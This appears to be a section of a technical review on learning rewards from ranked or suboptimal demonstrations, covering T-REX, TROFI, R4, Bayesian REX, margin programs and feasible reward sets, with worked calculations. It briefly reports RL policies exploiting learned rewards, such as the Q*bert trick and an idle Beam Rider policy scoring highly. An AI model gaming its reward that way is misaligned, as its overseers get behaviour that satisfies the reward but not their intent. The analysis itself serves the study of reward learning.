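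T-REX treats every ranked pair as the result of a noisy comparison. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under a reward function R, demonstration τⱼ beats τᵢ with probability

P(τⱼ beats τᵢ) = exp(J(τⱼ | R)) / (exp(J(τᵢ | R)) + exp(J(τⱼ | R))).

This probability equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = J(τⱼ | R) − J(τᵢ | R). It is ½ when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as d grows. The pairwise ranking loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. A pair with equal returns adds 0.69 to the loss. A correctly ordered pair with a margin of 2 adds 0.13, and a wrongly ordered pair with the same margin adds 2.13 (own calculation).

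Widening the gap between the returns of two correctly ranked demonstrations always lowers the loss a little. So if some reward can reproduce the whole ranking, the loss has no minimum, and the returns keep growing until training stops. The scale of the fitted reward then depends on how long training runs and on the optimiser's settings, not on the demonstrations.

### From ranked demonstrations to a policy

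Brown and colleagues turn the loss into a policy in four steps:

1. Draw a random pair of demonstrations and cut a piece of equal length from each.
2. Label the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. Train a neural network that assigns a reward to each state, using the pairwise loss on many such pieces.
4. Normalise the network's output and train a policy on it with reinforcement learning.

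The network takes only states as input, so the method also works with recordings that lack the demonstrator's actions. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, but cutting them into shorter pieces gives thousands of pairs. The experiments used 5,000 pairs for the simulated robots, with pieces 50 steps long, and 6,000 pairs for most Atari games, with pieces of 50 to 100 observations. Some labels are wrong because a piece from a lower-ranked demonstration can be better than the piece it is paired with.

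On Atari, the piece from the better demonstration never starts earlier in the game than the piece from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random start times. The rule avoids comparing the late game of a weak player with the opening of a strong one, and it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. However, a reward that only increased with time would label every pair with different start times correctly, whatever the ranking. In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained with short pieces scored no points, so they used whole demonstrations instead and kept only every third to sixth frame.

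Normalisation also differs between the two sets of tasks. For the robots, the learner receives the average output of five networks, with each output divided by its standard deviation. For Atari, a single network's output passes through a sigmoid, which maps every reward to between 0 and 1. This can change the learned ranking of trajectories. Step rewards of 6 and 0 add up to more than 2 and 2, but after the sigmoid the totals are 1.50 and 1.76. A step with a learned reward of 0 becomes worth 0.5, so the learner gains from every extra step it survives (own calculation).

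### The 2019 results

The robot demonstrations came from a policy that was still learning its task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Brown and colleagues used only its worst runs, ranked them by true return and measured how far each robot travelled. The last column gives the distance for PPO trained on the true reward.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | True reward |
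|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. The exception was Ant with 40 demonstrations, where the demonstrations were much better than those in the smaller set but the policy hardly improved. The learned returns correlated less strongly with the true returns on Ant.

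As with D-REX, the Atari scores are the best of three training runs. Each game had 12 demonstrations, and the experimenters hid the score and the number of lives from the network.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
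| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, but two of those successes are weak evidence for the quality of the learned reward. In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the policy still lost by two points on average. The start-time rule and the sigmoid would both encourage a preference for long games, though no experiment separated their effects. In Q*bert, the learned returns matched the true ones poorly, and the policy scored highly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy scored zero.

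In the other five games, the learned reward also correctly ranked play that was much better than any demonstration. The Space Invaders network gave its highest reward to a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstrator had ever cleared the screen. A policy can outperform every demonstration because the reward applies to states, and the policy can reach valuable states more often than the demonstrators did.

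Results were similarly split when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human score in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell short in two maze games, a genre that includes Hero. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, against a human best of 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, against 1,360.

### Rank weights inside the loss

The pairwise loss contains no rank weights, but its gradient does. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), and let Φₖ be the feature total of the demonstration with rank k, which is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The undiscounted return of that demonstration is then w · Φₖ. Gradient descent on the loss moves w in the direction

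the sum over all pairs i < j of (1 − Pᵢⱼ)(Φⱼ − Φᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the current reward gives to the correct order. If w starts at zero, every Pᵢⱼ is ½. Each pair then adds half the feature total of its better demonstration and subtracts half that of its worse one. The demonstration with rank k is the better one in k − 1 pairs and the worse one in m − k pairs, so the first step moves w in the direction

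the sum over all k of (2k − m − 1)/2 · Φₖ.

The coefficient equals the centred linear weight, k − (m + 1)/2. After one step, the fitted reward is therefore an aggregate reward with centred weights, where demonstration k has the component reward Φₖ · φ(s). With one feature per state, this component reward is the number of times the demonstration visited s (own calculation).

The negative weights are safe here because the components are visit counts, which contain no penalties. However, a state that every demonstration visits equally often still gets no reward.

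In later steps, the factor 1 − Pᵢⱼ changes the influence of each pair. It is 0.12 for a pair ordered correctly by a margin of 2 and 0.88 for a pair ordered incorrectly by the same margin (own calculation), so training concentrates on pairs that the reward still predicts badly. A demonstration's weight then depends on its contents as well as its rank, and no fixed formula describes it.

The derivation fits T-REX only roughly. A neural network starts from random parameters, so its initial returns differ slightly. Training on partial trajectories gives some parts of a demonstration more influence than others. T-REX also uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so the sizes of the first changes do not follow the weights exactly.

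### The five crossings

In the example of the five crossings, four of the ten pairs consist of two crossings through the same cell. Their returns are always equal, so these pairs have no effect. Of the other six, four favour Y: rank 5 beats ranks 4, 3 and 1, and rank 2 beats rank 1. Two favour X, because ranks 4 and 3 beat rank 2. With d = R(Y) − R(X), the part of the loss that can change is

4 log(1 + exp(−d)) + 2 log(1 + exp(d)).

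It is lowest when the model gives Y a probability of 4/6, so d = ln 2, or about 0.69. The learner goes through Y, whereas the rank-weighted sum favoured X by 8 to 7. As with centred weights, the choice of cell depends only on which cell's visitors have the higher average rank.

The table shows how the weights of the demonstrations change between the first step and the minimum of the loss (own calculation).

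| Rank | Cell | Weight at the first step | Weight at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | Y | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | X | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | X | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Y | −1 | −1.50 |
| 1 (worst) | X | −2 | −1.67 |

The fitted reward is too high for the rank-2 crossing, which shares a cell with the best crossing, so the rank-2 crossing's weight falls from −1 to −1.50. At the minimum, the weights for each cell add up to zero and the reward stops changing.

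The gap of ln 2 measures how consistently demonstrations through Y rank higher, not how much better Y is. If only the best demonstration had gone through Y, it would rank higher in all four pairs between the cells, and the fitted gap would grow without limit even if Y were only slightly better.

In this example, every whole crossing contains exactly one of the two cells, so comparing whole crossings cannot show whether X is better or worse than an ordinary cell. Comparing pieces of crossings can, because some pieces contain X or Y and others contain only ordinary cells. When a piece containing X is paired with a piece containing neither cell, the piece with X comes from the better crossing in 5 of 12 possible pairings. For Y, it is 5 of 8. Training on these pieces therefore pushes the reward for X below that for ordinary cells and the reward for Y above it (own calculation).

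### Fitting the whole order at once

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to complete rankings. It assumes the judge picks the best demonstration from the full set, then from those that remain, and so on, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(J(τ | R)). The listwise loss is the negative log probability of the whole ranking.

Its first gradient step also amounts to a set of rank weights. If all returns start equal, each pick adds 1 to the weight of the chosen demonstration and subtracts 1/n from each of the n demonstrations still in the set. The demonstration with rank k takes part in the picks from m demonstrations down to k, so its weight is

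1 − (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/m).

For four demonstrations, the table compares the two losses (own calculation).

| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Listwise | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The pairwise weights are symmetric, but the listwise loss weights the worst demonstration most heavily. That demonstration is passed over in every pick, and being passed over counts for more when fewer demonstrations remain. The imbalance grows with the number of demonstrations. With a hundred, the best has a weight of 0.99 and the worst has a weight of −4.19.

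This difference can change the decision. Suppose the best and worst of four crossings go through Y and the middle two go through X. The pairwise loss gives the two cells equal rewards, since two pairs favour each. The listwise loss gives a higher reward to X, the cell that the worst demonstrator avoided. The listwise loss is therefore the more cautious choice when a low rank means that something went badly wrong, but a poor choice when the lowest ranks are unreliable.

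If the judge instead picks out the worst demonstration first, the pattern reverses, and the weights from best to worst become 1.08, 0.08, −0.42 and −0.75. These are the rank-order centroid weights, multiplied by the number of demonstrations and shifted to sum to zero. In the original five crossings, the ordinary listwise loss also favours Y, with a gap of 0.55 instead of 0.69 (own calculation).

### TROFI: ranking part of a fixed dataset

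T-REX needs an environment in which the learner can practise. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) adapted it to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. Several of them work at the games company Electronic Arts, which can collect far more recordings of players than anyone could rank. Their method fits a T-REX reward to a ranked subset, uses it to label every state in the dataset, and trains a policy on the labelled data with the TD3+BC algorithm.

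TD3+BC looks for a policy π that maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the estimated long-run value of an action and a is the recorded action. The second term keeps the policy close to the data, where the estimates are more reliable. The factor λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q. Doubling all rewards doubles Q and halves λ, so the arbitrary scale of a T-REX reward does not upset the balance between the two terms (own calculation).

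Sestini and colleagues tested the method on twelve standard datasets from three simulated robots. They ranked the recordings by true return, so the experiments involved no human judges. The table shows this report's own averages of their normalised scores, where an expert policy scores about 100.

| Reward used to label the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 82.7 |
| T-REX, best subset size for each dataset | 84.8 |
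| T-REX, all recordings ranked | 80.0 |
| T-REX, 50% ranked | 82.3 |
| T-REX, 10% ranked | 80.9 |
| T-REX, 5% ranked | 80.3 |
| Same reward everywhere | 36.3 |
| Random reward | 25.0 |

In the main comparison, which uses the subset size that did best on each dataset in preliminary runs, the learned reward beats the true reward on average. With any single subset size used for all datasets, it does slightly worse. Ranking 5% of the recordings, which is ten recordings for one Hopper dataset, works about as well as ranking them all.

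On some datasets, the learned reward clearly beat the true one, for example by 80.3 to 59.3 on medium-quality Hopper data, but on one Walker2d dataset it scored only 52.7 against 78.1. Sestini and colleagues suggest that where the learned reward won, it was easier for the value function Q to fit. In the three cases where one reward did clearly better, Q also followed that reward's future returns more closely. They then applied a linear transformation to the true reward on HalfCheetah. This should leave the best policy unchanged, but performance improved, so the scale of a reward can matter in practice.

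When the experimenters randomly moved 20% of the recordings in the ranking, the score on one dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. They ran the same test in a 3D city game, but TROFI scored 34.5 there and a constant reward scored 33.1, so the game is a weak test of rewards. On a set of tasks with a robot hand, both TROFI and training on the true reward did far worse than behaviour cloning, which suggests that the offline algorithm is the cause.

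### R4: ratings instead of a strict order

A strict ranking forces a judge to separate demonstrations that look equally good. R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduced, uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one trajectory from each of the n rating classes, which have numbers from 0 to n − 1.
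2. Compute the discounted return of each trajectory under the current reward.
3. Convert these returns into soft ranks.
4. Change the reward to reduce the average squared difference between the soft ranks and the ratings.

Gradient descent can't use ordinary ranks, because a small change in the returns usually leaves them unchanged. Soft ranks vary smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

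The five crossings are rated from 0 to 4, and the loss is lowest when each cell's soft rank equals the average rating of the crossings that pass through it. That average is 2.5 for Y and 1.67 for X, so R4 also chooses Y (own calculation).

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. Many rewards fit the ratings, and the theorem does not help to choose among them.

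The pairwise loss, by contrast, can be lower for a reward that misorders a pair than for one that ranks every demonstration correctly. With three demonstrations, a reward that gives the right order but almost equal returns has a loss of about 2.08. Another reward that gets two pairs right by about 5 and one wrong by 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. A total loss below 0.69 guarantees the right order, because any wrong pair alone adds more than that (own calculation).

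The third assumption conflicts with how R4 trains. If soft ranks always equaled ordinary ranks, they would have no slope for gradient descent to follow. A second theorem therefore allows each soft rank to be off by less than (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten (own calculation). The soft ranks in the example above are off by 0.5 to 0.7, so they would fail this condition. Kharyal and colleagues report that the sorting method gives exact ranks in most cases when its smoothing is weak. On one task, 83% of runs across a wide range of smoothing strengths produced a successful policy.

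They also analyse errors in the ratings. Minimising the squared error moves a trajectory's soft rank towards the average rating it would receive from noisy judgements. The order therefore stays correct as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average, even if many individual ratings are wrong. The analysis leaves out the step of the algorithm that draws one trajectory from each class. If one class contains a single trajectory and another contains forty, the single one appears in every batch and has forty times the influence of each trajectory in the larger class (own calculation). Some participants in the user study produced classes of this kind.

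With simulated ratings, R4 learned faster or reached higher returns than RbRL, an earlier rating-based method, on all three tasks with fixed data. RbRL needs preset boundaries between the classes and pulls all trajectories in a class towards the same return. When the feedback arrived during training, R4 learned faster than all four competing methods on three of six tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Three of the competing methods learn from pairwise preferences. The budget counted one rating as equal to one comparison, but a comparison requires watching two clips, so R4 needed less work from the judge. T-REX was not among the competing methods.

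Eight people then rated clips of two simulated robots, with each person rating one or both. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Policies trained with R4 on these ratings reached average returns of 1,410 on Hopper and −27.7 on a reaching task, compared with 724 and −44.6 for RbRL. The sample is small, but it tests learning from human ratings, whereas TROFI's rankings were simulated.

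### Keeping a distribution over rewards

All these methods return one reward, although many rewards fit any ranking. T-REX's five networks do not solve this problem, because the learner receives only their average. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to unranked demonstrations. According to the paper, the distribution makes it possible to train policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and to collect more data where it matters.

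Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) extended T-REX to Bayesian REX in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. In this method, the probability of a reward given the ranking is proportional to its prior probability times the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the ranked pairs. A parameter β multiplies the returns and represents how reliable the ranking is.

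For the five crossings, with β = 1 and all values of d equally likely beforehand, the probability that Y is better than X is 81%. This is too high, because the calculation counts every pair as a separate judgement, although four adjacent comparisons imply the whole ranking. With the Plackett-Luce model, which counts the ranking once, the probability is 69% (own calculation).

Computing such a distribution for a large network would be slow. Bayesian REX therefore trains the network first, freezes everything except the last layer, and uses the 64 outputs of the layer before it as features φ(s) of a state s. The reward is w · φ(s), where w is the last layer's weights, so the algorithm computes each demonstration's feature total only once. It samples w by proposing small random changes and accepting or rejecting each according to the probability of the resulting weights. On a laptop, 100,000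 samples took about five minutes. Older Bayesian methods have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every sample, which would take more than ten hours per sample on these games.

Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested and beat T-REX in three. These five were the games in which T-REX's reward had already ranked better play correctly, and Hero, Pong and Q*bert were not tested. The features also came from additional training tasks that T-REX did not use, which may explain part of the gain.

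The distribution is most useful for checking policies. For each policy, Brown and colleagues computed the return under every sampled reward and took the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the emulator stopped had a true score of 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best trained policy in the comparison. The idle policy could be detected from its 5th percentile, which was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

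A low percentile shows that a policy is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar policy can still be good. In Breakout, a policy with an excellent true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, while an idle policy had a 5th percentile of 1. No demonstration scored above 32, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about play at the first policy's level. After the experimenters added one run of each policy to the ranking, the estimates changed to 289 and −13.5, respectively.

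That correction took two well-chosen additions to the ranking. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that chooses such comparisons automatically. It keeps a normal distribution over a few directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and updates it after each answer without reprocessing earlier ones. It then picks the pair whose answer should reveal most about the reward. An answer provides 0.71 bits of information if half of the sampled rewards give the first trajectory a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%, but none if every sample gives it 50% (own calculation). In simulated control tasks, the method needed no more comparisons than four other Bayesian approaches and ran much faster, while producing policies that were about as good.

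The trajectories in a comparison do not have to be real. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) creates imaginary ones by choosing random values for the reward features, and lets the trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features so that a person can compare them easily. For the five crossings, a single comparison between two routes that are identical except that one goes through X and the other through Y would address the question directly.

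## Rewards from margins and from bounds on suboptimality

Two other methods learn from demonstrators of unequal quality without using a formula to weight the ranks. Castro and colleagues look for the reward that separates the ranks as widely as possible. Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible one, and keep every reward that satisfies all the limits.

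### A quadratic program for ranked demonstrators

Castro and colleagues describe each demonstrator by a vector μ of feature expectations. Each entry of μ is the discounted total of one feature, averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories. If the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), the demonstrator's return is w · μ. The demonstrators fall into k ranks, and several can share a rank.

For each pair of neighbouring ranks r and r + 1, the program sets two thresholds. Returns in rank r should be at most a_r, and returns in rank r + 1 should be at least b_r. The difference b_r − a_r is the margin between the two ranks. The program chooses w, the thresholds and the slack variables ε and ς to maximise

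(b₁ − a₁) + … + (bₖ₋₁ − aₖ₋₁) − C · (sum of all slack variables)

under these constraints:

- w · μᵢ ≤ a_r + εᵢ for every demonstrator i in rank r
- w · μᵢ ≥ b_r − ςᵢ for every demonstrator i in rank r + 1
- a₁ ≤ b₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ b₂ and so on
- w has a length of at most 1, and no slack variable is negative.

Without the limit on the length of w, doubling the reward would double every margin. The slack variables allow a demonstrator to land on the wrong side of a threshold, with a penalty of C per unit of slack. Castro and colleagues set C to 1 throughout.

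Shashua and Levin introduced the program in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle* for ordinal regression, the prediction of ordered categories such as film ratings. They show that at most 2(k − 1)/C slack variables can be positive, so with three ranks and C = 1 there can be at most four violations. The program uses only the demonstrators' feature expectations, so solving it requires no reinforcement learning.

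### What an expert's behaviour can hide

In the three-action example, the expert's choice of a doesn't reveal that b is far worse than c. The example proves that a decision process can have a true reward and an approximate reward that both make the expert optimal, even though two other policies have equal returns under the approximate reward and returns that differ by an arbitrarily large amount under the true one. It doesn't prove that every IRL algorithm would choose such an approximate reward.

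The quadratic program solves the example if it also receives demonstrations of c and b, ranked in that order. With one feature for each state the actions lead to, it gives rewards of 0.71 for a, 0 for c and −0.71 for b (own calculation). The order is right, but the reward for c is always exactly halfway between the other two, whatever its true value.

### The weights inside the solution

The rank weights in this method come from the solution instead of being chosen. Shashua and Levin show that w is a weighted combination of the support vectors, which here are the demonstrators whose returns lie exactly on a threshold or on the wrong side of one. All other demonstrators have a weight of zero. Demonstrators at the lower edge of a rank push w towards their own features, and those at the upper edge push w away from theirs.

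With one demonstrator per rank and no slack, the margins add up to the best demonstrator's return minus the worst's. So w points from the worst demonstrator's features to the best one's, if the order of the others allows it. The implicit weights are 1 for the best, −1 for the worst and 0 for the rest (own calculation). Linear and centroid weights spread influence much more widely across demonstrators.

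With several demonstrators per rank, the total margin is the worst return in the highest rank minus the best return in the lowest rank, minus the spread of returns within each middle rank (own calculation). The program therefore favors rewards under which demonstrators in the same middle rank do about equally well. This is sensible if the ranks are real levels of skill, but less so if they come from cutting a continuous score into three parts.

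No reward reproduces the whole ranking of the five crossings. Raising Y above X by d adds d to the total margin but also adds C · d to the slack penalty. For C above 1 the program gives both cells the same reward, and at C = 1 every reward that puts Y at or above X is equally good (own calculation). T-REX's loss favored Y on the same data. Castro and colleagues describe their method as unambiguous because it always returns the same w for the same data. That claim holds if the total margin can exceed the slack penalty, but it does not hold here.

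### The grid and the taxis

In the 16-by-16 grid experiment, each cell was a separate feature, so w was the reward itself. The second-best policy avoided odd rows, while the two worst policies avoided even ones. The ranking therefore almost directly revealed the preference the method was supposed to find. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returned rewards that varied a lot with its random starting policy.

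In the other experiment, Castro and colleagues wanted to advise taxi drivers in Hangzhou on where to find passengers. From a year of GPS records for 5,000 drivers, they took the weekdays of one month, ranked drivers by the share of the day they drove without a passenger, and chose ten drivers for each of three ranks. The road network had 2,203 segments with two directions each, which made 4,406 states. Their computers could not solve a program of that size in 2011, so they divided the city into areas, solved a smaller program for each, and combined the results.

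The combined reward led to high values near bus stations, hospitals and the airport, although the best drivers did not visit the airport especially often. Mountain roads had low values. So did the city centre, which agrees with an earlier finding that successful drivers sometimes avoid its traffic.

These results are plausible, but nobody tested whether drivers who followed the advice would find passengers sooner. The ranking also mixes skill with working hours, and Castro and colleagues expected better results from treating different times of day separately. When the areas are combined, comparisons between them depend partly on how the map was divided, because each area's w has its own length limit of 1. If rewards are spread evenly, a typical road has a reward of 0.32 in an area with 10 features and 0.09 in one with 130 (own calculation).

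Slack variables can also help find ranking errors. Castro and colleagues suggest removing or moving the demonstrator with the largest slack, and report that removal greatly improved preliminary results on the related problem of finding fast routes. But large slack means only that a demonstrator does not fit a linear reward on the chosen features. In the five crossings, the judge may be right about rank 2, and the features may omit whatever made that crossing poor.

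In his preface, Castro says that he would not submit the paper for review in its current form, that the colours in the grid plots make no sense, and that he would want tests on more tasks. He no longer has the code or the GPS data. He posted the paper because Daniel Brown, the T-REX paper's lead author, wanted to cite the proposition.

### From ranks to bounds

A margin method still requires choosing how far apart the ranks should be. That choice is unnecessary if someone can state how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. Each such statement rules out some rewards, and those that remain form the feasible reward set.

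*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies the case of one optimal expert and several weaker ones with known bounds on their suboptimality. In its simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and a weaker expert takes A₂, with a return at most ξ lower. The optimal expert's choice implies R(A₁) ≥ R(A₂), and the weaker expert's bound adds R(A₁) − R(A₂) ≤ ξ, which limits how much worse A₂ can be.

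A weaker expert is informative only if they behave differently from the optimal one and the bound is small enough. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, no return exceeds 20, so a bound of 20 excludes nothing. Estimating the smaller set from samples can also require more data, particularly if the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions.

A ranking establishes that one action is worse than another, while these upper bounds limit how much worse it can be. In the three-action example, a ranking shows that b is worse than c. The bounds can show only that neither b nor c is worse than a by more than a certain amount, so a reward that treats all three actions alike satisfies them.

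### The constraints without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure, which gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s).

The shares add up to 1. A policy's normalised return is r · d, the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a) over all pairs. Its shortfall is the highest normalised return of any policy minus its own. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1.

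Suppose demonstrator k has occupancy measure dₖ and a shortfall of at most εₖ. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s), one per state, such that

- v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state) ≥ r(s, a) for every state s and action a
- (1 − γ) · (average v of the start states) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the best return available from s. The second requires demonstrator k's return to be within εₖ of that upper bound. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programming solver can handle all demonstrators together.

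The effect on the five crossings is very different from that of a weighted sum. If the choice of cell is a single step, with R(X) + R(Y) = 1, each crossing through X limits R(Y) − R(X), and each crossing through Y limits R(X) − R(Y). Only the smallest bound for each cell matters, so it makes no difference that three crossings go through X and only two through Y.

### Shrinkage and recovery

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. It makes the set smaller exactly when some reward still in the set gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above the declared bound. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

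ε′ < α/|Z|,

where ε′ is the new bound, |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.004 (own calculation). Kim and colleagues explain that such small numbers follow from the scale, since rewards that sum to 1 are tiny on average. But their own experiments use a bound of 0.1, for which the condition cannot hold once the demonstrators have visited ten pairs.

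A small set is useful only if the remaining rewards are right. Kim and colleagues measure the error as the largest shortfall that the truly optimal policy has under any reward in the set. They prove two limits on this error, both assuming that the declared bounds are correct.

One limit on the error depends on how close a mixture of the demonstrators comes to the optimal occupancy measure. If some mixture's occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by a total of 0.10, and the average suboptimality bound in that mixture is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. Since the error can never exceed 1, this limit gives little information when all demonstrators are poor.

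The other limit depends on coverage and does not need a demonstrator close to the optimum. A reward is wrong if the truly optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. Suppose a demonstrator's shortfall from that policy is within δ of their bound under some correct reward, and even larger under the wrong one. Their total shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the bound, so that reward is not feasible. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong reward, the error is at most δ.

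This requires bounds that are nearly exact as well as correct. It is also not enough for each demonstrator to know a different part of the task. Suppose a task takes place in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a right and a wrong action. The true reward is 0.5 for each right action. One demonstrator acts correctly only in room 1 and the other only in room 2, so each has a return of 0.25. The best possible return is 0.5, so the exact bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality is 0.25.

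A reward that reverses right and wrong in room 1 alone is not feasible, because the first demonstrator would earn 0 and fall short by 0.5. But a reward that reverses both rooms gives each demonstrator 0.25 out of 0.5 again, so the feasible set contains both the true reward and its exact opposite (own calculation).

### Portals and arithmetic tools

The grid experiment used 20-by-20 maps with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. The demonstrators knew how to use only some of the portals and ignored the rest. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL on 20 random maps. The table shows the average shortfall of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

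| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kth knows portals 1 to k | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The kth knows portals 1 to k | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| The kth knows only portal k | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| The kth knows only portal k | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second setting is more interesting because no demonstrator is good and none is clearly better than another, so a ranking would help little. Kim and colleagues omit ranking methods from the results. They say these methods performed worse than both alternatives, but give no numbers.

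The experiment does not test individual bounds, because every demonstrator had the same bound of 0.1, whether they knew one portal or all 20. The measure also does not rule out a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and would score a perfect 0. The return of a policy trained on the learned reward would therefore have been stronger evidence.

In the second experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues then measured how often the model scored a correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name.

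The feasible-set method succeeded in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. But the comparison is uneven, because the feasible-set method also received a baseline solution with "unknown" in place of every tool. Comparing the demonstrators with that baseline shows directly that naming the right tool is good. No experiment separates the effect of the baseline from the effect of the bounds.

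### The counterexample to ranking

Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which a T-REX-style ranking method fails completely while the feasible set is exactly right. The case has one state and three actions, with a true reward of 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ and a₃. Kim and colleagues leave the value of a small probability ρ open, and the table uses ρ = 0.05.

| Demonstrator | Behaviour | Declared bound |
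|---|---|---|
| Good | always a₁ | 0 |
| Two middling | a₁ with probability 0.05, otherwise a₂ | 0.95 each |
| Bad | always a₃ | 1 |

The ranking method receives three comparisons, in which the good demonstrator and both middling ones each beat the bad one. Like the feasible-set method, it must choose non-negative rewards that sum to 1. Two of the three comparisons mainly support a₂, so the method assigns the whole reward to a₂. The pairwise loss is 1.35 for this reward and 1.65 for the true one (own calculation). Under the fitted reward, the truly optimal action has a shortfall of 1, the largest possible. The feasible-set method avoids this error because the good demonstrator's bound of 0 allows only rewards that make a₁ optimal.

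The proof is correct, but the example favours the feasible set. Its data include an optimal demonstrator with a bound of 0, although the method is mainly meant to work without one. It also omits the two comparisons in which the good demonstrator beats the middling ones, which any complete ranking would contain. With those added, the loss is 2.30 for the true reward and 3.90 for the wrong one, and the best fit is exactly the true reward (own calculation).

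The fixed total is the third advantage, since more reward for a₁ leaves less for a₂. T-REX has no such limit. Its loss on the original three comparisons is only 0.02 with rewards of 6, 5 and 0, which put a₁ first (own calculation).

The example therefore shows that a ranking likelihood can go wrong when the comparisons are incomplete and unevenly distributed, but not that T-REX would fail on a full ranking of the same demonstrators.

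### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner needs one reward, and the feasible set usually contains many. It always includes the constant reward, under which no demonstrator has any shortfall. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises

r · (average occupancy of the demonstrators − occupancy of a baseline policy).

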